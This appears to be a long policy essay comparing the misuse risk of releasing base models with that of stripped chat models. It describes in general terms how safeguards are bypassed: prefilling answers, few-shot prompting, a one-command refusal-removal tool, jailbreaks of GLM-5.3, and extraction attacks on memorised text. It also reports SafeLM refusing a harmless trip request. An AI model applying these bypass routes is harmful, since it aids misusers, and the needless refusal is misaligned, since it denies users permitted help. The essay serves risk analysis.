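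The fine-tuned 70B chat model was probably a weak comparison. It scored 3.14 for relevance but 4.86 for clarity, which looks more like frequent refusal than rambling. If every answer had scored either 1 or 5 for relevance, an average of 3.14 would mean that nearly half scored 1. Lermen and colleagues had already reduced the same chat model's refusal rate to under 1%, so a competent attacker could have used a more compliant version.

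Another limitation is that GPT-4 judged how technical and accurate an answer looked, but nobody checked whether the instructions would have worked. The researchers revised their scoring guide until people approved 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations, so that figure isn't an independent check. The study shows that a prompt alone could make the base models of 2023 attempt most harmful requests and answer them in moderate detail. It doesn't show that they were more useful to someone seeking to misuse them than a chat model whose safeguards had been properly removed.

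### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models often refuse harmful instructions. Wang, Chen and colleagues assumed that such refusals are rare, since base models have had no safety training. Kissane's team gave 100 harmful instructions to small base models from the Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 families, using a format that labels the two speakers. On average, the base models refused 48% of the time and their chat versions 90%. According to the post's summary, base and chat models each refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

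Base models may refuse requests because their pretraining data contained conversations with ChatGPT, in which the assistant often declines. That could explain why refusals from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 read much like a chat model's. It can't easily explain LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. LLaMA 1 also refused about half the requests, in short, blunt replies. When the researchers strengthened its internal tendency to refuse, it often replied that it did not understand the request or could not do it. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that people online very often say they can't help because they don't know how. A base model may have learned to refuse from them.

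The format of the prompt also matters, because if it presents the second speaker as an assistant, the model predicts what an assistant would say. The researchers also tested Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public dataset. It refused 13% of the harmful requests in a plain format, and all of them when the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant. However, many of the answers were nonsense, and many of the refusals were again claims of incompetence.

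These refusals offer no more protection than a chat model's. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, the researchers found the same kind of internal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models, and suppressing it almost eliminated refusal. Safety training apparently strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. The method failed on LLaMA 1's base model, where refusal may work differently.

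Some apparent refusals are measurement errors. A chat template is the fixed formatting a developer uses to mark who is speaking, and it may include standing instructions called a system prompt. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested the Llama 2 7B base model on 80 harmful requests, with and without the chat version's template. With the template, the model repeated the system prompt, which contained words that the researchers' software counted as signs of refusal, so the model seemed safer. Kissane and colleagues also identified refusals by their opening phrases, but they read through answers as a check and warn against relying on their exact percentages.

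A real refusal may also reflect a lack of ability. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that, before any fine-tuning for the study, refused every harmful prompt it received in Hausa, a West African language. A judge rated 96% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless prompts. Judged by refusal rate alone, the model would have looked perfectly safe because it wrote Hausa too poorly to be harmful in it.

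### Newer base models

Developers now put much more assistant-like text into pretraining. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and the researchers accepted this as a limitation of their study. In *Trinity Large*, a January 2026 post, the American developer Arcee AI writes that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. Alongside the ordinary base version of its 400-billion-parameter model, it published an earlier checkpoint trained without such data, for researchers who wanted to study pretraining by itself. The two could respond quite differently to the same harmful question.

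The most informative recent test used Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave it 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones with similar wording. The prompts labelled the speakers but included no examples. They collected eight answers to each request, and a separate model judged refusal and harmfulness. The base model refused 56.3% of the time on harmful requests and 5.5% of the time on harmless ones. It gave harmful answers to 27.3% of the harmful requests. The remaining sixth or so of its answers to harmful requests neither refused nor contained anything the judge considered harmful. The 27.3% may overstate how often the model gave useful help, because the judge also counted answers that only began to comply or repeated the request.

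The researchers then supplied the first few tokens of the answer and let the model continue. The model refused between 17.7% and 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the opening. The opening that produced the most refusals also made it refuse 89.1% of harmless requests. Another led it to refuse 81.9% of harmful requests and only about 4% of harmless ones. Changing only the punctuation and spacing around that opening raised the share of harmful answers from 0.2% to 42.4%.

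A single refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how a base model behaves. The researchers attribute the differences to the training data, where certain openings tend to come before certain kinds of text. Their comparisons of hidden states provide correlational support for this, but their direct experiments with altered training data tested mathematics, not refusal. Openings that encouraged or discouraged refusal affected two Qwen3 base models much as they had affected Olmo. However, the opening that made Olmo more selective instead made the Qwen3 models refuse harmful requests less often.

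Some researchers deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a related method that inserts regular reflections on safety into pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, this method cut the success rate of one set of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant cut it to 1.01%. Such training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the same paper, SafeLM, another safety-focused model, declined to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

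A base model from such a process may often refuse a beginner's plain request. But these results provide no evidence that it would still refuse after fine-tuning, or when a user controls how its answer begins. Teaching a model to refuse is also different from filtering out dangerous knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues found much harder to reverse.

### How far "no jailbreak needed" holds

The claim about willingness is mostly right for someone who knows how to prompt a base model. Plain examples were enough to get Llama 2 to comply, and a different opening more than halved Olmo's refusals. Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends partly on how the word is defined. Supplying the start of an answer is also a known way to attack chat models, and anyone running either kind of model on their own machine can do it. The base model has less resistance to overcome, but a user may still have to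 work around its refusals. The claim is much weaker for someone who types a question into an ordinary chat window, because in that format Olmo refused more harmful requests than it answered.

The claim is even weaker on usefulness. Hossain and colleagues scored the harmfulness of Mistral 7B's answers from 0 to 1 before tampering with the model. The base version scored 0.31 and the chat version 0.64. Their reading of the answers suggested that the base model scored lower because it followed instructions poorly. In this case, the chat model would have been more useful to a misuser who relied on prompts alone, since it had little safety training to remove.

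But newer base models may need less help to be useful. Wang, Dravid and colleagues, who mainly studied mathematics, found that the right two-token opening raised Olmo's accuracy on a standard set of problems from 42% to 78%. A version of Olmo trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Qwen3-14B rose from 72% to 87%, again matching its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. These base models could already reason through such problems but often didn't start their answers that way. The large gap between DeepSeek's chat model with and without its reasoning mode may therefore overstate what an attacker would lose by starting from a base model.

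The same may not hold for every model or skill. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspect that the effect is strongest where the pretraining data contains a lot of written-out reasoning. Their trained models had gone through only one round of reinforcement learning, while commercial post-training has many stages. A model can answer a mathematics problem in one response, but developing a working cyberattack may take hundreds of steps, with errors to notice and correct. The tests in which base models did best with a prompt alone did not involve such long tasks, and Llama 3's base model struggled with even a second question.

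## Comparing what users of different skill gain

People who can't remove a chat model's safety training can download a copy from which someone else has removed it, which is usually easier than learning to prompt a base model. This weakens the second objection to the argument that a base release changes little, namely that a base model takes less skill to misuse because it has no safety training to remove.

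### Four groups and three routes

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on standard software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use public tools to fine-tune or edit models.
- Professional teams can fine-tune an entire model and build it into larger systems, such as AI agents.
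- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

Anyone in these groups could try to get a compliant model by prompting the base model, altering the chat model, or downloading a copy that someone else has already altered. The table compares these routes for a model of about 8 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found this size to be the most common among modified models. The times are rough estimates and exclude download time.

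| Route | Skill | Time | Hardware | What the user ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the base model | Installing a model, and finding or writing good worked examples | Minutes with someone else's prompt, perhaps hours without | A good home computer | A model that often tries to answer but may ramble, refuse or handle follow-up questions badly |
| Altering the chat model | Knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, now often just the use of a free tool | Minutes to hours, plus any failed attempts | A good home computer or a rented GPU | An assistant that answers most harmful requests, perhaps with some loss of ability |
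| Downloading a stripped copy | Knowing what to search for, and installing a model | Minutes | A good home computer | A similar assistant, from a maker the user may know nothing about |

The stripped copy is the easiest choice for ordinary users because they can ask it questions in a chat window, as with any other assistant. A base model usually needs worked examples before the question, and people who have never heard of stripped models are unlikely to know this technique, called few-shot prompting. Somebody could publish a good prompt for others to paste in, which would remove most of that difficulty. But a beginner would probably need to ask follow-up questions, and the base models in earlier tests did much worse on those.

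Skilled developers can take any of these routes. The base model saves them from having to alter the chat model, but altering it now takes much less work. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to a single command. The number of accounts publishing models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face then grew from about 640 to more than 1,055 in under five months. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company says this was once a job for a senior data scientist, but can now be done by a person with internet access and a laptop costing about $400.

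The skill argument was therefore stronger in 2023 or 2024, when far more people than now could prompt a base model but could not edit a chat model.

Professional teams and well-resourced actors can remove the safety training from any chat model they can afford to run, so a base release doesn't remove an obstacle for them. They may want the base model as a starting point for their own training, but that would expand what they can build, not reduce the skill they need.

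### Ready-made stripped copies

Even if altering a model were still difficult, one professional team could do it and share the result with ordinary users. Tse and colleagues consider such interaction between the groups more important than what any group can do alone.

Many people have already shared such copies. In September 2025, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had loosened their restrictions. The search found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold the files for one model) from 1,303 accounts. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads for about nine-tenths of these repositories and had no figures for the rest.

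These downloads don't show how many people have a stripped model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated systems and repeat downloads inflate the total. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download to the total. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models whose makers wanted livelier fiction. For comparison, one popular Qwen chat model had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Still, if only one download in a hundred went to a new person, more than 400,000 people would have had a copy.

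Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them. Other people had made most of the copies so that the models could run on ordinary computers. Makers published about 89 originals a month before the free tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. Together, the originals and copies made up less than half a percent of the 2.67 million public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted on the site in February 2026.

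10a Labs did not manually check its AI classifier's decisions, so its totals are approximate. Other counts support the same conclusion. Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models stripped by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, based on a slightly wider set of labels.

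Modified models mostly comply with unsafe requests, as their makers promise. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied at least partly 80.0% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. A model's size made little difference to how often it complied.

Model size probably does affect how useful the answers are, since *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) found a wider safety gap in larger models for biochemical and hacking skills. Yet 41% of the repositories found by 10a Labs contained models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. An ordinary user's copy with the safeguards removed is therefore likely to answer harmful requests, but with limited skill. A base model small enough to run on the same computer would have similar limits.

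Convenience seems to matter more than the number of models available. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models, and classed a quarter of them as openly malicious. Developers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began at about the time ready-packaged versions became easy to install, months before the free tool increased the supply of models. A base model that needs careful prompting lacks this convenience, even if its weights are just as easy to download.

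Some people pay for access to an uncensored model instead of installing one. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that sellers often took an existing uncensored model and charged for access to it. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped model from a hobbyist and now openly sells access to it and other models, at prices starting from 20 cents per million input tokens. Such services may still be unusual. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large online marketplace. Where such services exist, they remove the need for hardware as well as skill, which a base release does not do.

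Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum where someone asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended the free stripping tool. One exchange proves little about criminals in general, but it suggests that advice about stripped models reaches people who couldn't have made one without help.

### How soon copies appear

Ordinary users can't use a copy of the chat model with its safety training removed until someone has made one. If a developer publishes the base and chat models together, the base model could be the only version without safety training for a while.

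For recent large models, this period has been at most a few weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, with the weights due two weeks later. Stokel-Walker reports that by early October, Hugging Face had removed a stripped copy that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. That copy must have appeared within about six weeks of the planned release, and others may have appeared much sooner.

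Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a tighter limit on the wait for an unrestricted version. Moonshot AI announced the model on 24 October (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026) and promised the weights by 4 November (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). On 11 November, 18 days after the announcement and a week after the deadline for the weights, Stokel-Walker reported that someone was advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face. An advertisement doesn't show that the model works, so the wait for a good copy may have been longer.

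Smaller models probably have shorter gaps. Sokhansanj noticed that the number of modified models tended to jump after major releases, which suggests that some people are ready to strip new models as they come out. 10a Labs found one maker who had used the free tool on 72 model families in 79 days.

Releasing a base model also adds less risk when the chat model's safeguards are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but other researchers can check the result because the weights are public. An attacker with a published jailbreak would not have had to wait for a copy of the model with its safeguards removed.

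### Evidence from terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, has tested how models respond to requests from would-be terrorists. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results of a pilot in July, with almost 2,500 prompts across 27 models. The testers asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list.

About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then gave the information. Describing the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

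The 27 models included two stripped open models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the testers spread their prompts evenly, each model received about 93. The true compliance rate on similar prompts is then probably between 81% and 94% for the first model and at least 97% for the second.

The estimates for these two models are fairly precise, but two models can't represent the thousands available. The results show that a person can download a model that almost never refuses to help with terrorism, but not how many stripped models are like that. The 80% average from Sokhansanj's larger sample suggests that many are less compliant. A model can also comply without being useful, and the announcement gives no separate figure for how much usable help the stripped models provided. It mentions no base model among the 27, so the pilot can't show whether a base model would have been easier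 to misuse.

The other results also count against the skill argument. Two unstripped Mistral models ranked near the bottom for safety, alongside the stripped ones. An ordinary user could get help from some chat models by claiming to be a researcher, which takes less skill than any of the routes in the table.

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents and has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The announcement doesn't connect any of them to a base model.

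This is only weak evidence that attackers don't use base models. A company that runs a chatbot can keep records and hand them to investigators, but a model on someone's own computer may leave no trace outside it. Public cases also reflect what people were using months or years ago. Michigan Public reports that a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. Nobody appears to have confirmed the claim, and "uncensored" could describe either a stripped model or a base model.

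### Where a base model could still save skill

A base release could still help less skilled people in the days before a good copy of the chat model with its refusals removed is available. To benefit, they would need enough hardware to run the base model and enough knowledge to prompt it, but be unable or unwilling to use a tool that removes refusals. They would also have to be in too much of a hurry to wait for the copy. A delay of a week or two would hardly matter for most crimes, but it could matter more if the model finds software flaws, because attackers would be racing against people trying to fix them. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing the base model later.

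Copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 advertised as stripped suggest that size alone no longer stops people from trying to strip very large models. But few people have the hardware to run the base or chat version of a model with around 3 trillion parameters, so ordinary users would need someone else to host it. The host would need considerable skill and money, and would probably prefer a stripped chat model because customers would find it easier to use.

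Nobody might bother to strip the safety training from an obscure model's chat version. Stripped models cluster in a few popular families. In 10a Labs' data, Llama, Gemma and Mistral account for 84% of those with an identified Western original, and Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese ones. The lack of a stripped version usually wouldn't matter, since a misuser could choose a popular model that is at least as capable. It could matter for a specialised model, such as one with unusual knowledge of biology. If its developer published both versions, the base model might be the only one without safety training for a long time. The free tool makes this less likely, because one interested person could use it to strip the chat version without much skill.

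Poorly made stripped copies of the chat model may give a base model a more lasting advantage. The maker of one stripped GLM-5.3 claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's researchers removed the model's restrictions and got it to comply with all the harmful requests in one of their own tests. The tests differ, but a public copy may well be worse than what a competent team can make. Compression can also make a model less accurate. Ordinary users would have trouble telling whether a wrong answer came from the original model, the stripping or the compression.

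Users of a stripped chat model may also not know who made their copy. Sokhansanj could only tentatively identify the person behind one very popular account, using company records. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes through many hands, anyone who handles it can add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response that a particular input sets off). A stripped coding model might insert a flaw that gives whoever stripped it access to the user's computer. The base model comes from a known source, the original developer, but so does the chat model, which a careful criminal group could strip for itself. The base model is therefore safer mainly for people who worry about backdoors but can't use a stripping tool, and few people fit that description.

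The advantage would grow if hosting sites removed more of the models that have been stripped of their safeguards. Hugging Face bans models designed for malicious purposes, but stripping a model does not automatically break that rule, and Stokel-Walker found that many stripped models remained on the site after the October removal. A stricter policy could have some effect, since 10a Labs traced 52% of all compressed copies to three accounts. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, although 10a Labs says that copies of that account's models survive elsewhere.

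If copies of the chat model with the safety training removed became hard to find, an official base model would be one of the few models without such training that an ordinary user could still download from a mainstream site. The developer's decision whether to release the base model would then affect unskilled users much more than it does now.

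## Comparing the base with a stripped chat model

In the formula for added risk, B covers harms that only the base model makes possible. If a stripped chat model can do everything the base model can, B is zero, however dangerous the base model looks on its own. The two models share their pretraining, so any difference should come from post-training, which can hide what a model learned earlier as well as teach it new skills.

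### Turning gpt-oss back into a base model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss without its base models. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released a version of the smaller model altered to continue text as a base model does. According to VentureBeat, he fine-tuned it on about 20,000 documents of ordinary web text, which took four days on eight high-end GPUs. He trained about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion.

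The sample outputs on the model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, look much like a base model's. When Morris entered a question about the capital of France, the model added more quiz questions, including one about the president of Peru. It continued a friendly greeting as a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry. VentureBeat reports that the model would also give instructions that OpenAI's version refuses to, such as how to build a weapon. It reproduced word for word three of the six book excerpts Morris tried.

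Some people objected that this was not really a base model, because the fine-tuning stopped the model from treating every prompt as part of a conversation but left other effects of the earlier assistant training in place. Morris's own tests support the objection. When the prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes answered as a polite chatbot, and with OpenAI's chat format it could still reason through problems, though less well than before. Morris replied that he had recovered the base model's "distribution" with some error, meaning roughly the same probabilities for the next piece of text, and had never claimed to recover the original weights.

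The case shows that people can get a model that continues text freely and refuses less even when the base model is withheld. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this substitute is as good as the original, which might have reproduced all six excerpts or only the same three. The substitute also cost more than removing refusals alone. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, Morris's training would have cost about $2,300, whereas other researchers later weakened the refusals of the larger gpt-oss model for about $9. The substitute therefore makes more sense for someone who wants the text itself, such as passages from books, than for someone who wants answers to harmful questions and has little reason to pay the higher price.

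### How chat training hides memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorisation. Shorter matches may be coincidence.

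A base model is easy to test because it continues whatever text it receives. If it has memorised a novel, the opening of a chapter may be enough to make it produce the rest. A chat model given the same opening is more likely to reply with a comment on it or a question about what the user wants, even if it would not refuse to quote the book.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested only models that continue text, because their method does not suit chatbots. They moved through each of 200 books in small steps. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the probabilities of the separate tokens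 multiply. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

Most of the 14 models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter novel. Starting with only the first few words, the researchers extracted nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from the model.

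Chat training makes memorised text harder to extract but doesn't remove it. In 2023, ChatGPT seemed to emit memorised text about 50 times less often than any earlier model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) then described an attack that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and emit training data 150 times more often than in normal use, and three times more often than the base model used for comparison. The attack recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200. That weakness was specific to one model, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's post-training and recover thousands of examples. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting two whole books, nearly word for word,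 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed chat model.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of base and chat versions. It measured how much of each test book appeared in the outputs of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published in both forms. The base model reached 92.0%, while the chat model produced between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the chat model produced between 49.7% and 80.3% of the same books.

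Cooper strongly disputes these percentages. The measure counts any matching run of five words, far below the usual threshold of 37, and pools the matches from 100 outputs for each passage. The prompts were also detailed plot summaries, so a capable model could reproduce a short phrase by rearranging words from the summary. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on made-up stories, which should not have restored its recall of real books, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

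Liu and colleagues tried to measure coincidental overlap by comparing books with outputs that the fine-tuned models had written about unrelated books. The overlap averaged 11.1%. But the prompts for those outputs summarised the unrelated books, so the check could not detect phrases that a model had pieced together from a summary of the book being compared. Cooper recommends running the whole test on books published after the model was trained.

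Long matches are stronger evidence of extraction. Other models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned produced single outputs with more than 460 consecutive words from a book. Cooper accepts that such passages are real extraction and that fine-tuning can bring memorised text back. The order of the three Llama results is therefore believable, but the exact gaps between them are not. Fine-tuning on novels may have made the chat model better at turning a summary into literary prose, which would inflate its score. If so, the base model's real lead is larger than the measured one.

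The fine-tuned chat model in this experiment also differs from most stripped copies shared online. Those copies are meant to stop refusing, but they may still reply like a chatbot instead of continuing a book. An ordinary user who wants memorised text might therefore get more from the base model. A skilled user could fine-tune the chat model as Morris or Liu and colleagues did, but this would take more effort than using the base model and might recover less of the text.

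### Why copyright and privacy are different

Reproducing a text exactly can be the whole harm in a copyright or privacy case. It needs no planning or reasoning, so a base model's weakness at following instructions matters much less here than for an attacker who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

The weights themselves may also infringe copyright. Cooper and colleagues explain that a court could consider a model that has memorised most of a book an infringing copy, even if nobody ever extracts the text. In the United States, a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. Liu and colleagues add that copyright applies country by country. A developer that trained its model where the law allows it could still face claims wherever it distributes weights that contain copies. In 2025 the High Court in London rejected such a claim against Stability AI, which makes image generators,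 finding that the model did not store its training data.

If these arguments succeed, the developer's legal risk began when it published the chat model, whose weights also hold the memorised books. Releasing the base model could still weaken the developer's position. The US Copyright Office wrote in 2025 that effective limits on reproducing protected text can help a developer argue that its training was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. A chat model has some such limits, though fine-tuning weakens them, while a base model has none unless the developer built them into pretraining.

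The added harm to authors is probably small, since people who want to read a book for free have easier options. Of the 81 books that Liu and colleagues tested, 80 were already in at least one of two large pirate collections. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of their experiment would have cost about $11,500, and writing the summaries required a copy of each book. Extracting a book from a base model can be much cheaper, as the Harry Potter test showed, but few books are memorised that thoroughly.

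Privacy is harder to assess. If a web page with someone's address is still online, a model that repeats the address adds little harm. If the owner has deleted the page, the model may be one of the few places that still has it, and the person can't ask everyone who has downloaded the weights to remove it. The chat weights probably hold the same address, so the base model would add to the harm mainly by making the address easier to extract or producing it when nobody had asked for it. The comparison by Liu and colleagues covers only books, so it doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

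For weapons and hacking, a good explanation in the model's own words is usually as useful as the original document, and a stripped chat model is better at explaining than the base model. Exact recall could matter for a technical procedure in which one wrong figure ruins the result. But models tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on a reader website and their measure of how fully it was memorised. A dangerous document that a model has memorised is therefore probably common enough to find easily elsewhere.

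### Writing that sounds more human

A base model may also be better at imitating ordinary human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of model and human writing in several genres. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human range overall. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on one aspect of style where most other models failed. Instruction tuning pushed GPT-3.5's fiction further from human fiction.

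A chat model stripped of its refusals may not match the base model at writing fake reviews, scam messages or political posts that are supposed to come from many different people, because removing refusals probably leaves most of the chat model's style in place. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text, as Morris did, might close some of the gap.

The study measured linguistic features, not whether readers were fooled, so it is weak evidence of extra harm. The base models' advantage may also be shrinking. The researchers think davinci-002 did well partly because its training data contained no text generated by earlier models, and developers now include a lot of such text in pretraining. Results can also depend on a model's settings. A text-continuing version of GPT-3.5 did very well when it chose its words with some randomness and very badly when it always chose the most likely word.

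### The base model as a starting point for fine-tuning

A skilled misuser might want the base model in order to train it further, since in principle it has no refusals or chatbot habits to undo. Developers also start from the base model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used its base model to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, first on good examples and then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

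Starting from the base model made sense for DeepSeek because it had no finished chat model of that generation. Someone misusing the models would already have one and would save little by repeating DeepSeek's work.

*Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a scientific model that can also read images, gave base and instruction-tuned versions of a model the same further training. The instruction-tuned version ended up slightly ahead overall, and clearly ahead in areas where post-training had already added skills. This suggests that instruction tuning does not spoil a model for later training, and that a fine-tuner can build on the skills it adds.

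This was scientific training by a well-equipped developer, so its results may not predict what happens when someone fine-tunes a model on a small harmful dataset. Hossain and colleagues did include harmful fine-tuning in their tampering tests, but found no consistent advantage for either version. Neither experiment gives a misuser a clear reason to prefer the base model.

The base model might be more useful in combination with the chat model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero and Gu, 2025) shows that open chat models readily reproduce examples from their own post-training, including examples that teach mathematics, long-context reasoning and safety. Training a base model on the recovered data gave it a meaningful part of the chat model's performance. A misuser could in theory use such data to give a base model some of the chat model's skills without its refusals. But the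 result would be an imperfect copy of the chat model, and stripping the refusals from the chat model itself is simpler and keeps more of its skills.

More generally, people can exploit the difference between the two versions only when both are public. This possibility belongs in B even if nobody can quantify it, because a stripped chat model can't replace the base model in that comparison.

### What post-training adds

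A stripped chat model has the skill it gained in post-training, which is much more valuable to most attackers than anything the base model offers. DeepSeek published test results for the base and chat versions of its V4 models, though it did not give both versions the same tests. The table shows scores for the larger model, V4-Pro, in percent.

| Test | What the model has to do | Base | Chat, answering immediately | Chat, with maximum reasoning |
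|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer hard exam questions in many subjects | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming problems | Not reported | 56.8 | 93.5 |
| SWE Verified | Fix faults in real software | Not reported | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | Not reported | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| Toolathlon | Use software tools over many steps | Not reported | 46.3 | 51.8 |

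Only MMLU-Pro allows a comparison, and the conditions differ. DeepSeek gave the base model five worked examples before each question and lists none for the chat model. The base model can write short programs. It scored 76.8% on HumanEval, an older and easier coding test, but DeepSeek gives no score for the chat version. The blanks in the table suggest that DeepSeek regards long tasks with tools as work for the post-trained model, but the base model wouldn't necessarily score zero on them.

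The smaller model, V4-Flash, better illustrates the value of post-training. It has less than a fifth as many parameters as V4-Pro, yet its chat version scored 83.0% on MMLU-Pro without extended reasoning, almost ten points above the V4-Pro base model. On the test of factual recall, however, the V4-Flash chat model reached only 34.1% with maximum reasoning, against 55.2% for the V4-Pro base model. An attacker would probably do better on reasoning tasks with a small stripped chat model than with a large base model, but would want the larger model, in either version, for obscure facts.

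Base models outperform their instruction-tuned versions in some studies. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that several base models did better on grade-school mathematics when the prompt contained no worked examples. For Llama 3 70B, instruction tuning lowered the score by as much as 32.67%. The tuned versions caught up only when they received examples. Base models also did better on a set of medical calculations. So instruction tuning can damage a skill, or at least make it harder to elicit with some prompts.

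A wider comparison suggests the opposite. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models know statistics about real populations, and the instruction-tuned model did as well as its base or better in every model family. Tuning raised the score from zero on several tasks, although a few scores fell. The comparison left out Phi-4 because its developer had withheld the base model over safety concerns.

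These two studies mostly cover short questions. The case for the chat model is stronger for long tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing an attack and correcting it when it fails. DeepSeek trained one of its specialists for similar agent work, and the base model never received that training. Stripping might damage some of these skills, and DeepSeek's scores are for the unaltered chat model. But the stripped copy would have to lose a great deal of skill before the base model became the better tool.

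GLM-5.3's improvement at exploiting software flaws came from post-training, so publishing its base model would not give an attacker any of that improvement. A stripped copy of the chat model would probably keep most of it. For hacking, B is therefore likely to be close to zero.

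## Evaluating the base before release

Developers' own papers show that base models get fewer safety tests than chat models, so critics of base releases also argue that the risk may be unknown when the weights go public. This matters less if testers removed the chat model's refusals and trained it further in its most dangerous skills, because they may already have seen the worst that the base model could do.

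### What developers test

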